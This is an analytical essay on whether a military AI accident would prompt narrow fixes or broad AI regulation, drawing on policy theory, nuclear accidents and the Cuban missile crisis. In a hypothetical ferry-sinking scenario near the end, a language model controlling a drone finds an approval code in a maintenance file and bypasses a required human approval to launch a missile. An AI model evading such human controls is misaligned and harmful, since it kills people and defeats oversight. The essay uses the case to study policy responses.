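# Whether a military AI accident would act as a warning shot for AI safety

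## What would count as a warning shot, and as a response to it

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in it worry most about successors to today's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that could escape human control or make mass killing easy. Governments find it hard to legislate against a danger that nobody has seen, so some in the field expect serious rules only after a smaller disaster, which they usually call a warning shot.

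Armed forces are an obvious place to look for an AI warning shot because they already use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and guide some weapons, and their mistakes kill people. After an accident, such as the disputed February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, governments might write rules for AI in general. Or they might conclude that the problem was a faulty weapon, bad data or poor doctrine, and fix only that. Writers on the subject use the same few terms in incompatible ways, so it helps to define them before weighing which response is more likely.

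### Warning shots and their near-synonyms

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that leads people with power to act against a larger danger of the same kind. An event that leads to no such action does not count, however harmful it is. A near-miss, meaning an event that could have caused a disaster but did not, counts if somebody in authority acts on it.

Other definitions are narrower. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people more worried about later catastrophes. A mistaken air strike on one town would not be a global catastrophe, however many people it killed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the same site, uses the term for a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing ends its developers did not intend)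 that stops short of an existential disaster, which excludes a strike caused by an old map. The wider definition covers both misalignment and mistakes like the old map, which is an advantage when nobody knows at first what investigators will find.

The research group AI Impacts compared the related terms in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) and noted that they are no more precise. The loosest is "warning sign", which covers any event that raises concern about some category of existential risk, whether or not it does harm. An exceptionally persuasive book could be one.

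The term "fire alarm" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, whose 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a psychology experiment. In 1968 Latané and Darley sat groups of three students in a room that filled with smoke, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky attributes this to a fear of looking foolish, which an alarm removes because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about what it means. He predicted that AI would produce signs of danger like the smoke, but never an alarm. *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to the essay, disputes the psychology on the grounds that people frequently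 ignore real fire alarms. Whoever is right about that, an event counts as a warning shot only if somebody powerful acts on it, whereas a fire alarm need only make it socially acceptable to act.

In the study of protest, a "trigger event" is a shocking incident, deliberate or accidental, that shows the public a social problem in a new and vivid way. The American activist Bill Moyer used the term in 1987. Rose's examples in *Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan* are Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 and NATO's announcement in 1979 that it would deploy new American nuclear missiles in Europe. A campaign of rallies and civil disobedience follows a trigger event. Officials may resist it for years, so an accident can start a movement long before it changes a law.

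AI Impacts also lists the "Sputnik moment", when a country realises that a competitor has an ability it lacks and resolves to do something about it. *Warning shots*, another EA Forum essay, cites the American reaction to Sputnik as proof that shocks change institutions. It does show that, but the United States reacted by spending more on science and rockets. A military AI event could similarly push a government to develop more AI, sooner.

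### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the idea of a warning shot is confused. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people took the threats as an early sign of something grave, others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and many found Sydney funny. Gwern argues that people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

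Near-misses have the same ambiguity. People who hear that Cold War commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons may conclude that the world was lucky, or that the danger was never great because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. Gwern connects this to the "normalization of deviance", the habit by which organisations get used to small faults because nothing bad followed the last one. This habit is why reports on industrial accidents describe so many ignored warnings.

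Part of the objection does not apply to war. For Gwern, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, and if people had died, everyone would call it a disaster. Military accidents do kill people, and nobody will find them endearing. Deaths show that something went wrong, but officials still have to decide whether AI was a cause (attribution), and then whether the fault lies in one product or in AI more generally. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a mid-2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, treats the perception of AI's role as what matters, whether or not AI was responsible.

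The historical cases that AI Impacts collected give some support for putting this much weight on interpretation. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but it added to the European opposition that led to a de facto moratorium on them. COVID-19 killed millions, yet the suspicion that it came from a laboratory produced no significant change in policy. AI Impacts studied some of these cases more closely than others, and the causal links are loose, but the number of deaths still looks like a poor predictor of how extensive the response will be.

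We can avoid Gwern's circle by deciding beforehand what would count as a response. For any accident, we can then ask what governments changed afterwards, how far the change reached, and whether they would have made it without the accident. The last question is usually the hardest to answer.

### Three kinds of military accident

How officials interpret an accident depends a lot on the kind of accident. The simplest kind to picture is the failure of an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. For example, a drone might mistake a bus for a troop carrier and destroy it.

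The American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon counts as autonomous under the directive even if an operator can step in and stop it. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, as many homing missiles do. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve them again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any weapons and only determines which systems need the extra scrutiny, as an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on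 national-security law, explains. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, mistakenly believe that it bans certain weapons.

The directive also shows that the Pentagon has already anticipated this kind of accident and has a repair in mind. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A "failure" can stem from a coding error, jamming, an enemy cyberattack, human error or a situation nobody foresaw. Before a weapon enters service, the reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

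A wrong recommendation from a decision-support system is a less clear case. Such a system sorts intelligence and recommends targets or plans, but people make the decisions. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts review large volumes of surveillance imagery and video. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports that it has since grown into a platform that combines data from many sensors to identify objects, assess threats and support operational decisions. Every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, now uses it, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo that would give it stable long-term funding. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank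 CSIS, credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

If Maven or a similar system marks the wrong building and an officer approves the strike, people could blame the model, the database behind it, the officer, or the commander who gave the officer half a minute to decide. It is also unclear whether Directive 3000.09 would apply, since it excludes systems that are not weapons.

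The line between software that advises and software that fires is also shifting. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes after conversations with Palantir in May 2026, Rozouvan reported that parts of the company's software can run automatically until a person approves the target, after which the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. This leaves the person little to decide beyond approving the target. The definitions of autonomous weapons are in dispute, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them while keeping their basic structure.

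Escalation at machine speed differs from both of these because it can happen without a malfunction. Two rival navies might have automated defences monitoring each other across a strait. One system classifies a manoeuvre as hostile and switches on its targeting radar. The other detects the radar and readies its missiles. Within seconds both sides are firing, though no commander has chosen to. Each system may have worked as its designers intended. If so, investigators would find no faulty part, and a simple repair would be harder to offer. Each government may also blame the other's navy and overlook the software.

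### Four levels of response

Suppose a decision-support system labels a clinic as an ammunition depot, an officer accepts the label, and an aircraft bombs the clinic. The reforms that might follow vary in scope.

| Level | What the reform changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device, software or data | The contractor corrects the map database and retrains the image-recognition model |
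| 2 | Procedure, training and doctrine | The air force orders a second analyst to check every proposed target against photographs less than a week old |
| 3 | Rules for military AI as a class | The legislature requires independent testing of all AI that the armed forces use in targeting |
| 4 | Rules for AI in general | The legislature requires outside safety tests of every frontier model before release, whoever the customer is |

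Reforms at levels 1 and 2 are narrow responses, and reforms at level 4 are broad ones. Reforms at level 3 fall in between because they reach well beyond the system that failed but do not cover civilian AI. One accident can produce reforms at several levels, sometimes years apart.

The scale measures the reach of a response, not its strength or merit. A binding order to check photographs may save more lives than a vague law about all of AI. A narrow response is also sometimes the correct one. If an outdated map caused the clinic's destruction, testing chatbots before release would not have prevented it.

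A response's level does not depend on whether it is national or international. If the two navies in the strait agreed to keep their drones ten kilometres apart, the agreement would be international, and possibly valuable, but still at level 2. One country acting alone could reach level 4 by passing a law on all frontier models. Treaties and summits tend to look broad because of who takes part, so it is worth checking what they cover.

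### The two rival answers

The argument for expecting a broad response is that after an accident, advocates no longer have to ask legislators to act on a hypothetical scenario. Legislators can instead, as *Preparing for a warning shot* puts it, "respond to demonstrated failures", and ministers can discuss measures that now look politically impossible, such as mandatory oversight or a pause in development. Maven already incorporates language models, the kind of AI behind consumer chatbots, so people could connect a targeting error to AI in general more easily than they once could. However, *Preparing for a warning shot* is openly exploratory, concerns misaligned AI more than military error, and concedes that the reaction to a warning shot could just as well be a bad one.

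Those who expect a narrow response reply that armed forces already have investigators, manuals and contractors to deal with an accident, and will find something to fix. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that blame for harm involving armed robots in war and policing may fall on the machines, their manufacturers and the departments that deploy them, rather than on the development of the underlying AI. It also calls a backlash over systems like Maven "quite a stretch", because the military gains so much from them. However, that judgement concerns Maven when it works, and might not hold after a lethal mistake.

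A deeper version of the narrow answer appears in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI. The piece argues that an AI capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. The remedy will then be designed for that weaker system. Developers may even argue that the solution is a smarter model. After the bombing of the clinic, for example, a contractor could say that a better model would have recognised the clinic.

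Both sceptical works call for governments to act now rather than wait for a disaster, so doubting warning shots suits their case. But *Will there be warning shots?* also provides the best counter-example to its own pessimism. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials had already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a response that goes just as far beyond its cause, if officials already had the broader measure ready.

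## Why a military accident might or might not lead to wider AI rules

The invasion of Iraq followed a pattern that political scientists have studied since the 1980s, in which an emergency gives officials the chance to carry out a plan they already had. Their theories can help work out what else has to be in place before an accident changes a law, and how far the change is likely to reach, but they cannot predict what a particular accident will lead to.

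### Problems, solutions and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the most influential of these theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people involved in health and transport policy. He thought that noticing problems, drawing up options and choosing between them go on separately, rather than in sequence as people usually picture. He called these activities streams, and thought that major change happens only when all three meet.

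The problem stream is whatever officials are worried about at the moment. They have time for only a few of the many problems they could worry about, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that officials' choice does not reflect any objective measure of importance. Officials may also lose interest in a problem unless they know that somebody has a solution.

Solutions come from the policy stream, where specialists in legislatures, universities and lobby groups try out ideas on each other and revise them for years. *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, a page of extracts from Kingdon's book, compares these ideas to molecules in the primeval soup, which collide and recombine. The ideas that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to both specialists and politicians. This process takes much longer than public attention lasts, so specialists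 usually need to finish a proposal before the accident that makes it popular.

The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and elections. A minister can agree that a problem is real, know of a good solution, and still see no advantage in acting. When all three streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which major change is possible. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their favourite proposals to the current problem, but most windows close before anyone succeeds.

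In Kingdon's theory, a military accident first affects the problem stream. If an air force bombs a clinic because its software mislabelled the building, the air force can correct its database and issue a new checking rule within weeks, since its staff and contractors do such work routinely. A law on frontier models would have to come from other people, who would need a finished bill and would have to persuade legislators that it was relevant to the bombing. The theory therefore suggests that responses are narrow by default and that broader ones depend on preparation.

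The theory has limits as a guide to war. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers define its terms inconsistently. Of the 334 articles they found that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, about 65% concerned health, governance or the environment. Defence may work differently, since armed forces can keep their problems secret. Cairney and Zahariadis also mention foreign policy as a possible exception to the rule that American presidents can raise problems more easily than they can solve them.

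### What a shock does to a debate

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for anything that suddenly draws attention to a problem, including a politician's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, prefers his narrower 1997 definition. Under that definition, a potential focusing event is rare, causes harm or suggests that harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time.

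A lethal AI accident would be harmful and affect a particular place, but it might not meet the other two requirements. Mistaken strikes are common in war, and Birkland thinks one more event adds little information when similar events are already common. Armed forces may also know about an accident for weeks before the public does, which gives them time to decide how to explain and fix it.

Birkland no longer assumes that disasters make the causes of a problem clearer, partly because of the September 11 attacks. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock, but the debate that followed went beyond screening and cockpit doors. Specialists revived almost every idea they had ever had about aviation security, including better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport staff. Congress passed the Patriot Act before the 9/11 commission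 existed, and the political right had wanted many of the law's provisions for years. Birkland concludes that a large event becomes a symbol, and each group gives it whatever meaning suits its goals.

A military accident could prompt a broad response even if it had little to do with frontier AI, but a general or a contractor could just as easily interpret it differently.

Legislators' powers also limit the response. Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress approved harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security because it could legislate on those. A military accident would go first to the committees that oversee the armed forces, which know a lot more about targeting software than about chatbots. But American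 legislators often attach their own proposals to other people's bills, so a rule on frontier models could pass as part of a defence bill.

Birkland warns that nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until afterwards, and he looks for effects over the following two years. By that standard, a full account of the response to the Minab strike won't be possible until February 2028.

### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

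Kingdon and Birkland focused mostly on domestic politics, but comparisons of Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest five conditions that help a disaster lead to an international agreement: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests align, and a solution is ready.

On 28 March 1979, mechanical faults and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It released very little radiation and killed nobody, but around 140,000 people left the area. After a presidential inquiry (the Kemeny Commission), the American nuclear regulator reformed operator training, emergency planning and its approach to human error. The industry also founded an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Foreign governments sent observers and revised some of their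 own procedures but signed no treaty.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months, governments had agreed two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. One requires early notification of nuclear accidents, and the other covers assistance after them.

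| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | The IAEA existed, but American bodies could handle the repairs | The IAEA had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both Cold War blocs belonged to it |
| Clear cause | Yes: equipment failure and operator error | Yes: fallout pointed to a Soviet reactor |
| Harm across borders | None | Contamination from Ukraine and Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany |
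| Political alignment | Other governments had little reason to negotiate | Neighbours wanted action, and the Soviet Union was adopting a policy of greater openness |
| Ready solution | Domestic rules and training | Conventions that the IAEA could draft quickly |

The IAEA existed at the time of both Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the cause was clear both times. The most obvious difference is that Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which showed that countries had no duty to warn their neighbours. But Chernobyl was also a far worse accident, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each condition mattered. Severity alone does not seem to be enough to produce binding rules, since the 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and led only to a non-binding action plan.

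The international conventions that followed Chernobyl deal with what governments do after an accident, which is closest to level 2 and not the broader response. The American reforms after Three Mile Island included training (level 2) and regulation of commercial reactors as a class (level 3). Those reforms continued a tightening that Birkland says began in 1974 or earlier. Supporters of the industry told Congress that Three Mile Island was a success because the backup systems had prevented something worse. A defence ministry could easily make the same argument about an AI near-miss.

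A military AI accident would probably meet fewer of the five conditions than Chernobyl did. Chernobyl's fallout threatened many countries at once, whereas a missile that crosses a border usually hurts one side. Scientists can trace fallout to a reactor, but investigators of a mistaken strike might have to decide whether the model, the data, the operator or enemy jamming was to blame. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which has both the expertise to draft an agreement and the standing to bring rivals together.

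The ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to prepare for an accident. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could damage it, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers found a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a UN body already had the framework for a treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

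These five conditions are about treaties, so an accident that meets few of them might still produce broad rules in one country.

### Could a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about what a crisis could do. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, they argue that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible in normal times. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller powers want access to the technology and are reluctant to annoy its suppliers.

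A crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block them. One possible crisis in the paper is an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target and starts an international conflict.

The paper's precedents are mostly civilian. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks and a new body to monitor financial stability. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their national cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19 was much more disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the differences to four factors: whether people frame the event as an isolated failure or a shared threat, whether a legitimate authority takes charge, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors'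 incentives align.

The first two factors could hinder wider rules after a military accident. The defence ministry, which has the experts and the classified records, would probably get the authority to investigate. It would also have the strongest interest in calling the accident an isolated failure. Chatham House mainly recommends preparing in advance, including with draft treaties, formal emergency powers for AI safety institutes, and back-channels between rivals. This could also help with framing if a safety institute had the right to examine the system itself.

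The bigger difficulty is that the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 each hit many countries directly, while a single mistaken strike would not unless it escalated. The paper makes a good case that a crisis can speed up cooperation, but an agreement that frightened governments reach quickly could still be narrow. The paper also acknowledges that crises have not reliably led to good governance.

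### A stricter set of tests

Supporters of a halt to frontier AI development have proposed a more demanding checklist because they want a response that restrains AI, rather than just any reform. The event must be reasonably likely, and it must happen early enough for governments to act. It must be visceral, sudden enough that people experience it as a single moment, and unexpected enough to make them reconsider their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, and it must provoke a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Well-placed advocates must also have a credible policy ready.

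Military uses of AI do poorly on this checklist, though for different reasons. Command software such as Maven has spread gradually and now has an estimated 80,000 American users. Most of what it does is secret, so the public has little to react to. Some operators are sceptical at first, but their doubts reportedly fade as they use it and come under pressure to work faster. If a rival caught up, American officials would probably want to move further ahead.

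Decades of films have taught audiences to fear armed robots, but the real ones have arrived gradually. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Neither the missions nor the capture caused much alarm abroad. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and people who hear this may ask for more robots.

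A third possibility is that AI systems write software for existing drones that lets one upgraded drone defeat ten ordinary ones. Security officials would certainly notice, but the government that had the software would want more of it. Any desire for limits would come mainly from governments that knew they had fallen behind.

In all three cases the AI works, and a strike that killed the wrong people would give critics a much stronger argument. But people would still be tempted to respond to many accidents with more AI. If Anyone Builds It describes a civilian version of this problem, in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon and AI companies might then demand the freedom to build AI for pandemic defence even faster.

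However, the backlash test may be too strict, because a government can regulate a technology without turning against it. American power companies kept running reactors under tighter rules after Three Mile Island. Similarly, a defence ministry could buy a better targeting model in the same year that the legislature requires safety tests for frontier models.

### Reasons to expect a broad response

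The most intuitive reason to expect wider rules is that military accidents are vivid. People can understand a video of a burning bus without the technical explanation that a paper about misaligned AI needs. Birkland's work on the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill supports this up to a point. Pictures of oil-covered animals in the Alaskan wilderness made the spill far more shocking than a similar one in an industrial port would have been. Environmental groups appeared before Congress more often after the spill and named it in their testimony. Oil companies appeared less often and tried to talk about spills in general.

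Vivid pictures draw people's attention but do not determine what they ask for. Pictures of the Alaska oil spill made people think about oil tankers, and pictures of a burning bus would make many think about drones. Advocates of broad AI rules would have to persuade Congress to treat the bus accident as one example of a general problem, as the oil companies tried to do with the spill.

A military accident would also reach defence officials and intelligence agencies, who have money, access to secret records and considerable influence over heads of government. Many of them have probably paid little attention to warnings from AI researchers. They might take the danger more seriously if a system they had tested and approved did something they could not explain. This argument seems stronger to me than the one from vividness, but it depends on the accident being hard to explain, because officials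 who are used to equipment failures will not change their view of AI after one more.

Finally, rival powers might be frightened by the same event. If two navies' automated defences nearly started a war, neither government would want a repeat. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, which shows that enemies can agree on something when both have had a scare. But the hotline did not limit either side's weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues note that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities, so shared fear seems more likely to lead to better communication (level 2) than to joint rules on frontier models.

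### Reasons to expect a narrow one

If armed drones kill the wrong people every few months, the public will get used to it, and perhaps no single incident will seem to call for a new law. Kingdon's interviews suggest that repetition can have the opposite effect when events come close together. The transport specialists he interviewed brought up aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. The second accident made the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. So people are most likely to get used to accidents when they are spread out and each has its own explanation.

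Concern could also build without a major shock. *Warning shots* argues that people already care about the dangers of AI but are not paying attention, so smaller incidents, job losses and public statements could be enough. If that is right, it would matter less that people get used to military accidents, because the pressure for general rules would come from elsewhere.

In war, a government can also blame the enemy. If its missile hits a hospital, it can say that the enemy jammed the missile's guidance or hid soldiers in the building, and sometimes this will be true. The public then directs its anger at the enemy, and limiting one's own AI starts to look like a concession. Blaming the enemy is harder if the accident happens during an exercise or harms the country's own troops. Even in peacetime, though, people may not agree on the facts. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*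 describes COVID-19 as a massive focusing event that came with a flood of misinformation and political polarisation.

Military accident investigations normally try to establish which part, person or procedure failed, so that the unit can operate safely again. Investigators who look for a local cause will usually find one, and nobody asks them whether the country should regulate frontier AI. For an autonomous weapon covered by Directive 3000.09, a quick software repair should also be available from the start.

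An inquiry with a wider mandate could look beyond the immediate cause of an accident. The Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island examined more than the faulty valve and the confused operators, and its work led to changes in the nuclear regulator itself. A wide inquiry into an AI accident would also need to start early, while legislators were still deciding what to do. The 9/11 Commission began work more than a year after the attacks, and by the time it reported, Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security.

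### When the narrow reading is correct

A narrow response to a military AI accident would often be based on a correct diagnosis of what went wrong. People who work on frontier AI safety worry that very capable systems might be misaligned and resist correction. An image-recognition model that mistakes a clinic for an ammunition depot has mislabeled a picture, as much simpler programs have done for decades, and is not pursuing goals of its own.

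Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that very capable AI will be hard to control. Image-recognition models will sometimes confuse clinics with depots whether or not capable AI is hard to control, so the bombing of a clinic after such an error should leave her estimate at about 20%. Now suppose a general-purpose model knowingly evades a restriction, and that this is five times as likely if capable AI is hard to control as if it is easy to control. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies her odds by five, from 1:4 to 5:4, which raises her estimate to about 56%. These numbers are made up, but the calculation does not depend on how many people died.

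A broad response to the clinic bombing could even do harm. Legislators might use their one opportunity on rules that would not have prevented it. They might also conclude that the real danger of AI is bad image recognition, and take warnings about more capable systems less seriously once that problem was fixed.

The accident may still reveal quite a lot about the people who use advanced AI, even if the misclassification reveals little about the technology. Perhaps the officer approved every target the software suggested, or the ministry skipped tests because a rival was catching up. Those habits would be dangerous with any AI system, and more so with a more capable one. They would justify rules for all military AI (level 3), such as independent testing. Justifying a level 4 law on the same grounds would require evidence that civilian developers skip the same kinds of checks.

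### One accident with two causes

Suppose two countries are in a dispute over some islands. One night, one country's armed drone sinks a passenger ferry, and 90 people die. Somebody on a nearby boat films it, and the video is online within an hour.

In one version of the story, an image-recognition model labelled the ferry a landing craft because its training data contained few pictures of ferries with trucks on deck. An officer had 20 seconds to check the label and approved the attack.

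In the other version, a general-purpose language model was managing the patrol, with instructions never to attack without an officer's approval. When the officer was slow to reply, the model found an approval code in a maintenance file, entered it and launched the missile. Its logs show that it had registered the instruction and worked around it.

| Test | Image-recognition fault | Model acting against instructions |
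|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Likely, and possible with old technology | Less certain; depends on armed forces giving such models real authority |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, with the same video |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Not very; mistaken strikes are familiar | Very, at least to people outside AI research |
| Attribution | Divided between the model, its data and the officer | Mostly the model, if the logs become public |
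| Backlash | Against the drone programme; a better model looks like the answer | Possibly against frontier AI; a more capable model looks like a risk |
| Ready response | New training data and a longer check | Tests of whether models obey restrictions, if somebody has already drafted the law |

The ferry, the victims and the video are identical, so both versions equally meet the tests people usually apply to a warning shot. They differ in surprise, blame and remedy. I would expect the image-recognition fault to lead to reforms at levels 1 and 2, and perhaps level 3 if officers turned out to be approving nearly everything. Those reforms would mostly be the right response.

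The disobedient model gives legislators a much better reason to act at level 4, particularly if the developer sells a similar model to banks and hospitals. Even so, they might not. The ministry could classify the logs, describe the incident as a software fault and change the approval code. It could also ban general-purpose models from controlling weapons, which would be sensible but only a level 3 rule. Civilian AI laws often exempt military systems, so the authorities responsible for frontier models might have no right to investigate.

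A lot would then depend on whether researchers could reproduce the behavior in the commercial version of the model. If they could, legislators would have evidence about frontier AI that did not rely on the ministry's cooperation. Otherwise, the public would have only a video of a sinking ferry and the ministry's explanation of the cause.

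## The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

People who argue that a military scare can change policy often start with the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The crisis eased on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Within ten months the two governments had agreed to set up a direct communications line and signed a treaty against nuclear tests anywhere except underground.

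Diplomats had discussed both measures for years before the crisis, so their adoption afterwards does not show that the near-miss acted as a warning shot and caused them.

### Eleven hours for one letter

Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev normally went through their embassies. At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy a letter in which Khrushchev hinted at a settlement. The embassy had to translate it and send it on by telegram. According to the State Department's copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, but this letter took longer.

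Both sides improvised ways to communicate. That evening John Scali, a television reporter, met Alexander Fomin, the Soviet spy chief in Washington, in a hotel coffee shop to pass on a message about a settlement Fomin had suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts that Khrushchev's letter was arriving at the White House as they talked and seemed to confirm Fomin's proposal. Historians now think Fomin probably acted without Moscow's approval, so the Americans may have read the letter in light of an offer Khrushchev had never made.

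A second letter followed on 27 October, adding a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy's advisers basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. By 28 October both leaders were using the news media to save time. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance on the radio. Kennedy began his answer, in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), by explaining that he was replying before the official text had reached him. The White House released the answer publicly 28 minutes before the State Department telegraphed it to Moscow.

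Some misunderstandings came from what the messages said rather than how slowly they arrived. On 24 October Kennedy read an angry letter from Khrushchev about the blockade and concluded that the Soviet ships would run it. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) points out that Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter, and that they turned back more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line. Khrushchev preferred to sound defiant, so a faster line would only have delivered the same misleading letter sooner.

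### What the leaders knew at the time

On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Both governments knew about this within hours. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), the Soviet ambassador reported that the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told him that night that the American military wanted to return fire. The Americans did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky* (1987), a former adviser to Khrushchev insisted that Khrushchev had forbidden any provocation, and still called the shooting a riddle.

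Another U-2 got lost on the same day. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, was collecting air samples near the North Pole to study Soviet nuclear tests, and the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. He strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in the Soviet far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort him home. Kennedy heard about the flight that afternoon. Khrushchev complained the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy apologised for the pilot's error. So both leaders knew that a navigational mistake could have started a war, although the public learned about the American fighters' nuclear weapons only much later.

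Neither leader had this kind of knowledge about the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the events from the crew's recollections. American ships hunting the submarine had dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. It came up on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannons firing. Savitsky thought the war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the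 officer in charge of the torpedo.

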